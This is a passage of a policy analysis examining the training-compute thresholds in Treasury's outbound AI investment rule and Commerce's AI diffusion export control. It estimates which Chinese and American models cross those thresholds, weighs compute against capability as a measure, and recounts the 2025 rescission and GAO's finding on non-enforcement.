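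Treasury also asked whether the amount of training compute was enough by itself. It wondered whether the definition should account for:

- specialized models that need less compute because their training data are of high quality
- models that users can fine-tune or retrain to remove safety features
- techniques that improve performance in other ways, such as having a model write out its reasoning step by step

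The final thresholds do not adjust for any of these. Treasury's definition of developing a system includes removing safeguards, but this does not change the compute thresholds.

### Treasury's choice of 10^23 for notifications

No commenter expressed a preference among the three notification figures. One wanted investment restrictions to target only models above 10^26 operations. Others asked for a clear rationale and for consistency with the government's other AI policies. According to Treasury's summary, another commenter was concerned about assessing risk with "floating-point operations per second," a unit of speed that Treasury had not proposed to use.

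The Treasury Department chose 10^23 operations based on the number of publicly known Chinese models that the rule would cover. It described models just above this threshold as being at the lower end of the large models released by then, in both scale and capability. But it did not publish its count or list the models, so readers could not tell how many Chinese models would have fallen below 10^24 or 10^25, or how many covered models Treasury would have considered too few.

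A low threshold suits notifications because they are meant to show the government where American money is going. Treasury wanted to identify trends in particular sectors and use them to decide whether it needed further restrictions.

Treasury also argued, more broadly, that any system trained with more than 10^23 operations is "by nature" sophisticated enough that it could contribute to military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. This is harder to accept for every system. By the formula 6ND, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and a company could train a model of that size to translate product descriptions. The chance that an army could use it is a reasonable ground for asking an investor to report the deal, but it would be a weak ground for banning the deal.

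### Treasury's choice of 10^25 for the prohibition

Several commenters asked Treasury to start the general prohibition at 10^26, the least restrictive option. They thought this figure would better target models that pose an acute threat and would match the 2023 AI order. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already taken 10^25 operations to train. Another supported using a compute threshold because, despite its limitations, it was easier to administer than other criteria.

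Treasury chose 10^25 after considering several factors:

- the public comments and advice from government experts
- the thresholds in the AI order and the reasons for them
- estimates of how computing power would change as AI developed
- the nature, number and origin of existing models at each level from 10^23 to 10^26

It did not explain how much weight each factor had. It mainly justified the chosen thresholds by saying they covered "a number of models" from China whose scale and capability had implications for national security. It published no names or count for this threshold either.

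A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered few or no Chinese models at the time. Treasury did not say this, but it would explain why the origin of existing models mattered. A ban at 10^26 could still have had some effect, because the rule also covers a company that raises American money specifically to train a model above the threshold. The ban would not have affected companies working just below that level.

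Treasury's prohibition threshold was stricter than the AI order's reporting threshold. Suppose an American developer and a Chinese developer had each trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations in late 2024. The American model would have been below the order's threshold, while the Chinese model would have been at five times Treasury's. Commenters who wanted consistency had a fair point that the government was treating the same amount of compute very differently. But the two policies did not need the same threshold, because the order was meant to give the government information about American developers, and Treasury's rule was meant to stop American investors from helping Chinese ones.

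Treasury did not directly answer the comment about widely available models. If customers can already buy access to a model trained with 10^25 operations, a Chinese company's model trained with as many operations may add little to what a foreign military can obtain. The better argument for the ban is that an investor's money and advice could help the company build its next model.

Another commenter proposed a hardware-based ban covering companies with computing clusters large enough to train frontier systems, judged by network speed and maximum computing capacity. Such a test could identify a company before it trained a large model. Treasury noted that the idea resembled a reporting requirement for clusters in the AI order and planned to consider it for a later update. It wanted more time to make sure the rule would not restrict clusters built for consumer and commercial uses.

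### The lower figure for biological data

The main reason Treasury gave in the draft for treating biological models separately was that models trained primarily on biological sequence data, with more than 10^23 or 10^24 operations, could enable people to design biological weapons. Treasury did not explain why this danger arises with less compute than the dangers of general-purpose models.

The question about specialized models in Treasury's draft suggests why the threshold for biology is lower. A general-purpose model uses much of its training to learn languages, programming and facts about the world. A model that only predicts the structure or function of proteins doesn't need that knowledge, so it may become very good at its task with a small fraction of the compute. A general threshold of 10^25 would then miss advanced biology models. This is a plausible reason for a lower threshold, but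 it does not show that 10^24 is the right one.

The choice between the two alternative thresholds for biological models affects mid-sized models. Training a protein model with 15 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data, for example, takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations. If Treasury had chosen 10^23, it would have banned American investment in a Chinese company that developed such a model. Under the final rule, the investment is only notifiable, assuming the model has no prohibited end use and the company is not on a government list. The notification threshold is 10^23 for every kind of data, the same figure the AI order used for biological models.

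One commenter had recommended 10^24. Treasury had asked in the draft whether biological models should be subject to notification instead of a ban, and the commenter who preferred notification cited the open-source nature of life sciences research. Treasury kept the ban and replied that its thresholds covered Chinese models trained primarily on biological data. The reply showed that the ban would apply to some models, but it did not address the objection that nobody had established how biological risk changes with training compute.

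BIS had no separate threshold for biological models in ECCN 4E091, although it too was worried about them. It warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could make weapons easier to produce by giving non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting. A laboratory in Boston could have sent a closed protein model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations to a foreign customer without needing a license under that entry, while the outbound-investment rule would have barred an American fund from buying a stake in a Chinese company that developed the same model.

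BIS did not explain this omission. It argued that controls on "general purpose models behind the frontier" would be ineffective because foreign developers would offer similar models. But a specialized biological model can be at the frontier of its field with far less compute than the leading chatbots use, so the argument does not show whether controlling such models would work.

### Commerce's case for 10^26

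The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from the premise that training compute is a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, based on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. Researchers disagreed about whether developers should prioritize more parameters or more data, but BIS did not have to settle that dispute because a compute threshold counts both equally. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, as does training one with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

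BIS cited a consensus that more compute improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". ECCN 4E091 applied one threshold, 10^26 operations, to every architecture, but the consensus does not establish that this much compute produces the same performance in all of them. A correlation between compute and performance also does not show how much compute should trigger a control.

BIS ruled out a threshold below 10^26 operations because it concluded that controlling models trained with less computation would be ineffective. The weights of these models were already stored around the world, and such models were available from foreign sources.

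The foreign sources are the stronger part of this argument, because a foreign military that can get an equally good model from a foreign developer gains little by stealing an American one. Storage abroad would not by itself have made a control ineffective, since BIS's license requirement also covered reexports and in-country transfers. But BIS treated all models below 10^26 operations as a single class and published no evidence about the upper end of that range. Foreign models trained with 10^24 or 10^25 operations do not show that a closed American model trained with 9 × 10^25 had a foreign equivalent.

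BIS based its case for controlling models from 10^26 operations upward on a forecast. It found that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities", but it expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. It attributed this view to technical experts from across the US government. Elsewhere in the preamble, it cited assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. As BIS described them, those assessments were about advancing AI in general and did not link the risk to a 10^26 threshold. BIS did not publish test results that outsiders could use to judge the forecast.

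The figure therefore reflected a judgment about where a control would be useful and workable in January 2025. The high threshold also kept the rule narrow, so trade in most AI models could continue with little restriction.

### Why the general thresholds differ by a factor of ten

Treasury released its final rule on October 28, 2024, 11 weeks before the diffusion rule took effect. BIS had not yet published a comparable figure when Treasury finished its rule, and BIS's explanation of 10^26 does not mention Treasury's 10^25.

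The agencies' stated reasons help explain why their thresholds differ. BIS looked at the global frontier because an export control works only if buyers cannot easily get an equivalent elsewhere. Treasury wanted to keep American money and expertise from helping Chinese developers advance, so it looked at what they had already built.

To BIS, a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have been evidence that a control on American models of that size would fail, since a foreign source already existed. Treasury would have treated the same model as a reason to restrict investment in the company that made it. This fits Treasury's view that investment restrictions may need to cover less advanced technology than export controls do.

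Outside analysts suggested that the European Union's AI Act may also have influenced Treasury's thresholds. A 2024 legal commentary on LexBlog observed that the thresholds "appear to align" with the act's reporting requirements, though they reached further than expected. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Treasury's general prohibition uses the same figure, but the act has no lower threshold for biological models. Treasury did not cite the act as a factor in its choice, and its stated interest in the number of Chinese models is better evidence of its reasoning than the matching figure.

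### How the agencies planned to update the figures

Both agencies expected the thresholds to become outdated. Under notes to sections 850.217 and 850.224, the Treasury Secretary must "periodically assess" whether Treasury's compute figures still address the national security threat and update them as appropriate through public notice. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and, where appropriate, other agencies. The notes set no interval for these assessments.

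Three commenters told Treasury the figures would probably need to change. One asked for a chance to comment on each update and protection for investors whose existing holdings might become covered. Another wanted Treasury to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Treasury agreed that the thresholds would likely need to evolve and promised to keep consulting industry, but it did not commit to a formal comment period for every change. It did not expect to apply updates retroactively. For example, if Treasury lowered the prohibition threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, a fund that already owned a stake in the developer of a 5 × 10^24 model should not be penalized for having bought it, though a new investment in the same company would be prohibited.

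Treasury also promised to watch for better ways to measure AI capabilities, and BIS made a similar promise for export controls. BIS planned to review its country limits on chip exports every year but gave no such schedule when it explained the 10^26 threshold. Note 2 could raise the effective threshold when someone published a more capable model. Foreign closed models could not raise it, even though BIS's argument about foreign sources applied to them too.

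BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the compute and data for their largest models by several multiples each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold set at the frontier in January 2025 would then be a tenth of the frontier level by September 2026. By BIS's reasoning, the control would become less useful as foreign developers passed 10^26 operations.

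Better training methods complicate the choice of a new figure. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. To control that capability, an agency would have to lower the threshold. But foreign developers could also reach the capability more easily, so a control would be less likely to work, and no single compute figure can resolve this conflict.

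The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI, raised related points in its comment on the diffusion rule. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) named algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods, as a consideration for making and updating export controls. It also raised the distinction between pre-training and other uses of AI computing. That distinction matters because a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, and ECCN 4E091 did not count those operations.

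The online docket for the rule listed 67 comments as of May 16, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). MIRI submitted its comments on May 14, just after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, but wrote them to apply to US export controls on AI more generally.

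## Which models crossed the thresholds, and what training compute missed

Neither agency published a list of the models above its thresholds. The closest public substitute is a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much compute developers used to train their models. In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (April 2024), Rahman, Owen and You counted 81 models above 10^23 operations and another 86 that might have crossed that line but lacked confirmed details. By May 2025, at least 324 models were likely above it, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

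### How many models are above each threshold

| Training compute | Models | Date of count | Chinese | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | At least 324 | May 2025 | About a quarter | Almost half in an earlier count |
| Above 10^24 | No separate count | – | – | – |
| 10^25 or more | 33, and 22 uncertain cases | Mid-2025 | 4 | At least 3 |
| 10^26 or more | 3 with estimates, 2 of them speculative | Mid-2026 | None | None |

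The Chinese share in the first row comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025. More than half of the models above 10^23 operations in that database were American. The open-weight share comes from an older version of the database, *Large-Scale AI Models*. Most of the open-weight models there took between 10^23 and 10^24 operations to train.

Epoch AI's standard cut-offs are 10^23 and 10^25, so its counts give only upper and lower bounds on the number of models above 10^24. This matters little for general-purpose models, because Treasury uses 10^24 only for systems trained primarily on biological sequences.

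The four Chinese models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models at or above 10^25 are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai. The list suggests that Treasury was referring to only a few models when it cited unnamed Chinese models to justify this threshold. If the estimates for GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25) are modestly too high, both models actually fall below the threshold. The open-weight models on the list include Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, none of them Chinese.

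Three American models have estimated training compute above Commerce's threshold of 10^26 operations. The first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations in a mid-2025 list and at 3.5 × 10^26 in a later table. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26. Epoch also gave a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its later tables have no figure for that model.

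The true number is almost certainly higher, because most of the models released in 2026 have no compute estimate in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run a year later. Growth may have slowed sharply, but the missing estimates make it more likely that developers stopped disclosing enough for anyone to measure it.

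Forecasts give a rough idea of what the public data miss. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. Its median projection for 2030 was 235 models, with scenarios from 61 to 528. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time, then assumed how many models developers would release each year and spread compute among them in the historical pattern. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. On these forecasts, a rule with a fixed threshold would cover far more models each year even if the agency never decided to expand it.

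### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI calculates compute from parameters and training data where developers publish them, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. When it has neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of the model in question. It takes the median of these estimates.

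Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating the compute of each. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which can be enough to change the legal result. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. An investor who relied on that estimate would have concluded that Treasury's rule banned the deal, when the rule only required the investor to report it.

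Epoch AI also labels its estimates by confidence. According to its documentation, "confident" estimates should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A likely estimate of 4 × 10^24 therefore covers anything from 4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25, which spans both the notifiable and prohibited levels.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the Chinese models that followed

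Published training details allow much better estimates. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a week before the outbound rule took effect. Its technical report describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and a training set of 14.8 trillion tokens. With the formula 6ND, the calculation is:

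6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 33 times Treasury's notification threshold and about a third of its general prohibition threshold. If the model is not intended for a prohibited end use and DeepSeek is not on a government list, an American fund could invest but would have to report the deal. An investor who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the prohibition threshold, and abandon the investment. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it.

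DeepSeek's next generation came much closer to the ban. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. Those figures imply 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 percent, or about a trillion training tokens, below the ban's threshold of 10^25.

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to imitate them. Treasury's approach to distillation counts all of this training. Even if an investor counts the shared pre-training only once, the specialists' own training and the final transfer probably bring the total above 10^25 operations. Americans would then be barred from investing in the company because of the last few percent of its training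 compute. DeepSeek has not published an operation count for the later stages, so an investor would have to ask for one.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot then trained the same model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make Kimi K2.5, raising the total to roughly 5.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI's figure is 5.8 × 10^24.

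In July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model of that size. About 104 billion of the parameters are active, according to both *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the company's paper, and Applied Compute, an American company that has trained the model further. With that many active parameters, training on about 16 trillion tokens takes 10^25 operations, Treasury's general prohibition threshold. Kimi K2 was trained on nearly that many tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on twice as many, so Kimi K3 is very probably above the threshold.

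| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis | Investment in the developer, on this model's compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens | Notifiable |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, speculative | Prohibited if the estimate is right |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, likely | Notifiable |
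| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, likely | Notifiable |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, likely | Notifiable |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 before later training | Published parameters and tokens | Probably prohibited |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.1 × 10^25 if trained on 33 trillion tokens | Published parameters, assumed tokens | Probably prohibited |

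The training compute estimate for Qwen3-Max is labeled speculative, meaning the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 operations, so it shows only that investment in Alibaba's model development would be at least notifiable. There are no estimates for other leading Chinese models of early 2026, such as GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max.

Zhipu's row shows that a company can also leave the outbound rule's prohibited range by learning to train more efficiently, because the threshold is fixed and the rule ignores past projects. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Zhipu's 2024 model GLM-4-Plus took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. GLM-4.7 took about an eighth as many and is far more capable. The lower compute did not help Zhipu, because Commerce put it on the Entity List in January 2025 and Treasury's rule bans otherwise notifiable investments in companies on that list.

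### Biological models

In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with at least 10^25 operations and found none. Without a separate threshold for such models, Treasury's compute-based ban would not have covered any known biological model.

A few models have come close to 10^24 operations or passed it. The Arc Institute in California and its partners trained Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 9.3 trillion DNA bases, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the same formula. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model. Treasury's ban doesn't apply to either model because their developers aren't Chinese.

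The best-known Chinese case is xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the company BioMap and Tsinghua University. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. That much compute would make investment in BioMap notifiable. If Treasury had set the prohibition threshold at 10^23, the stricter figure in its draft, the investment would be prohibited.

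### What Note 2 would have released by late 2026

Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule before Note 2, the exclusion tied to the best published model, had any practical effect. How the exclusion would have applied in 2026 therefore has to be inferred from outside estimates.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the most capable open-weight model at its release in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 (likely range 153.9 to 158.2) for it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to train a model of this size with 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Training compute between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations is much more plausible. The calculation in Note 2 also assumed the most efficient published training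 methods, which could only lower the estimate.

BIS did not want the Note 2 figure to fall when training methods improved, so an older, less efficient model might have kept it high. But Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model from before the rule, took only 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Either way, the figure stays below the control's 10^26 threshold, so the note would not have released any model from control. A stronger open-weight model published later in 2026 would have changed this only if training a model to match it took more than 10^26 operations.

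This result conflicts with BIS's reason for the exclusion, which was that nobody has an incentive to divert a closed model when a better one is free. Epoch AI scores Grok 3 at 138.7 and Grok 4 at 147.4, both well below Kimi K3, and lists both as available only through an interface. On Epoch's estimates, xAI would still have needed a license to export the weights of either, although anyone could download a better Chinese model. Both Grok models would have been exempt if the regulation had compared how powerful models were, as its preamble described, but it compared training compute, and the Chinese developers had used far less.

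Note 1, which let companies fine-tune published models privately, would also have mattered little. If Kimi K3 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a company could have added nearly 8 × 10^25 more in fine-tuning before the new weights reached the entry's threshold.

### How closely compute tracks capability

Two papers from 2024 set out most of the debate about compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and is cheap to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They saw it as an initial filter to be followed by closer evaluation, and did not think it should determine by itself which restrictions apply.

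Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods can make a small model outperform a larger one, so a fixed number of operations becomes a poor predictor of risk. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

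Models released since then support much of Hooker's argument. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 136.5 with about a sixth of the compute. Models of similar age can also get similar scores with very different amounts of compute. Grok 3 came out within weeks of that DeepSeek version and scores only two points higher, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, although Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about a hundred times as much compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 3 is ten times too high, xAI still used about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek.

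GPT-5 also scores higher than Grok 4, despite an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 training operations against Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. This comparison is weaker evidence because both estimates are speculative, and GPT-5 could easily have used more compute than Grok 4.

Progress within a single company can be just as fast. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. If trained on the same number of tokens, it would need at most a third of the training compute. The performance comparison comes from DeepSeek's internal tests, and DeepSeek attributes the result to a more diverse training set as well as the model's design. Moonshot claims a smaller gain for Kimi K3, a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over Kimi K2.

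The correlation that Heim and Koessler relied on still holds. Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores to within a factor of 2.2, although only by comparing models with similar efficiency. Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce their budgets. The Kimi K3 report argues that open-weight developers have neglected pre-training and must increase it to keep up with closed models, and Moonshot more than tripled its active parameters between K2 and K3.

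Training compute works reasonably well for finding the most ambitious projects in a given year, but badly for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous or better than one already available. BIS used it to decide both, and Treasury's ban relies on it to decide whether a model is dangerous.

### Computation that the count misses

Neither agency counts the computation a trained model uses to answer questions, which grows with the length of its reasoning. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations to generate a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14 operations and a 100,000-token answer, which may be much better, takes 10^16.

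DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash achieves results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. Flash still does worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex autonomous tasks.

Computation of this kind must be repeated for every question, so a thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it at full strength, and the chip controls are meant to limit access to those. This was a good defense of the thresholds in early 2025, but it weakens as costs fall. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In an August 2025 study listed under its *Open-weight models* research, it also found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

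BIS counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an outsider cannot work it out from a model's size and its training tokens. Epoch AI's figures imply that DeepSeek added about 18 percent to the compute behind V3 when it made R1. The increase may be much larger in newer models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which Kimi K3 was trained and tested, but readers cannot convert this number into operations without knowing how long the model ran in each one.

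Distillation is harder still to verify. Both agencies' rules count it toward their thresholds, but enforcement depends on facts the developer may hide. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing large-scale copying of its models' outputs to Chinese laboratories, but that nobody outside those laboratories knows how much this helped. If a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations of its own learned substantially from an American model trained with 10^26, Treasury's method would put it far above the prohibition threshold. A founder who disclosed this would be admitting to a breach of the American company's terms and would lose the investment.

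Falling training costs affect the low thresholds most. Rahman and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^23 operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024, which a small start-up can afford. Epoch AI estimates tens of millions for a model with 10^25 operations. Treasury can tolerate small start-ups crossing the notification threshold, but falling costs will gradually bring ordinary companies above the 10^25 threshold for the ban.

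### What the alternatives would require

**Capability tests** would measure what the agencies worry about. An exporter has the weights and could run the tests itself, but only after training the model, and it would have to repeat them for fine-tuned versions. The government would also have to choose the tests. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, of which 24 were for vision or acting as an agent and none covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but it trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

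Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, but the combined score can change when the data is updated, which makes it hard to use as a stable legal threshold. If a rule covered models that score 145 or more on Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall below the threshold in one version of the data, at 144.6, and above it in a later one, at 146.5, without any change to the model. The later score has an uncertainty range of 143.3 to 152.5, which includes the threshold. An exporter could not safely rely on this classification unless the government fixed each model's score on a certain date.

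An investor could easily assess an open-weight model's capabilities by downloading and testing it, or by looking up its scores. But venture funds often invest before a company has trained its model. Capability tests are impossible at that stage, though a founder can state a planned compute budget.

If the threshold were based on the developer's size, such as its yearly spending on AI research, exporters and investors would not have to count operations. An exporter would use its own accounts, and an investor normally asks for financial statements anyway. Companies that kept spending could not escape the threshold by training more efficiently. But a developer's size is weak evidence about a particular set of weights, so this threshold suits Treasury's rule, which is about companies, better than an export control. It would also miss small developers that build on someone else's model, although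 Treasury has refused to exempt small projects. An investor could not easily check the founder's figures against outside data, because Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing resources cover only five companies, all American.

Regular updating would keep compute as the measure but change the threshold, for example to a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models a year would meet that threshold in 2030, a much more manageable number than the 235 it expects above 10^26 operations by then. But the method depends on knowing the largest run. If that is Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, half of Commerce's figure. If another laboratory has secretly used 2.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26. Exporters and investors could not calculate the threshold themselves, so the government would have to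 collect the figures from developers and publish the result.

Investors would also need to know which threshold applied on the day they signed. An investment in a company with a model trained using 2 × 10^25 operations might be prohibited in March and only notifiable in April. Updating the threshold would be simpler for exporters, who could check the current figure before each shipment. But a threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute also removes controls on older models, whether or not they have become less dangerous.

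Heim and Koessler's approach, which uses compute as a filter to select models for testing, avoids some of these costs because only developers above the threshold would have to pay for tests. Treasury's notification requirement resembles the filter, since it collects information without blocking the deal. Its prohibition has no testing step, so an investor cannot rebut the compute figure by showing that the model is harmless. Commerce could have examined a model's capabilities when it reviewed a license application, but for most of the world the presumption of denial would have decided the outcome before anyone ran a test.

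## The withdrawal of the model-weight control in 2025

BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's entry for model weights. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, and told its enforcement officials not to insist on the licenses it required. The entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026.

### The announcement and its reasons

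The diffusion rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. They could use the new license exceptions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Early access to the exceptions did not help exporters of model weights, because the new entry did not require a license before May 15.

On May 13, Commerce announced the rescission in a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed officials not to enforce the rule, which he called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement later. Commerce gave three reasons:

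- The requirements would have stifled American innovation.
- They would have burdened companies with new regulation.
- The rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

Commerce's press release did not mention model weights or the 10^26 threshold. The diplomatic objection applies to weights, since BIS would have presumptively denied licenses for companies outside the listed destinations. The complaint about burdens is weaker, because Epoch AI later estimated that only one model released by then, Grok 3, exceeded the threshold.

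Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule since its release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Some US partners and allies had also protested. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the withdrawal opened up AI collaboration with countries the rule would have restricted.

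The main objection to the withdrawal concerned cloud computing. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not buy. An article in National Law Review argued that the diffusion rule had tried to close this loophole with ECCN 4E091 and red flag 28, its warning to cloud providers. Without 4E091, the loophole appeared to be open again.

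That is legally correct, but the practical loss was probably small at first. The red flag applied only to training a model that the entry covered, and Epoch AI has found no Chinese model large enough to be covered.

### A rule that was unenforced but still law

Commerce published two versions of the announcement. It wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process of changing the regulation, and that the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

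Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

GAO answered in May 2026 and treated the two parts of the announcement separately. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had not taken the necessary steps. The order not to enforce the diffusion rule was final and applied to every exporter, so GAO concluded that it was a rule.

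Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO distinguished this case from an Education Department policy that had delayed penalties for student borrowers for a year but still required them to make their payments. Commerce had suspended the diffusion rule's requirements for everyone, with no end date. GAO also cited Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

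The law firm Pillsbury noted that Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress. By GAO's reasoning, the non-enforcement policy had therefore not validly taken effect either. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 18, 2026, according to the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

The regulations did not change that summer. On August 7, 2026, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still set conditions for exporting "AI Model Weights specified by ECCN 4E091". Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS was not enforcing ECCN 4E091 in June, when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models by letter.

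### What this meant for an exporter of weights

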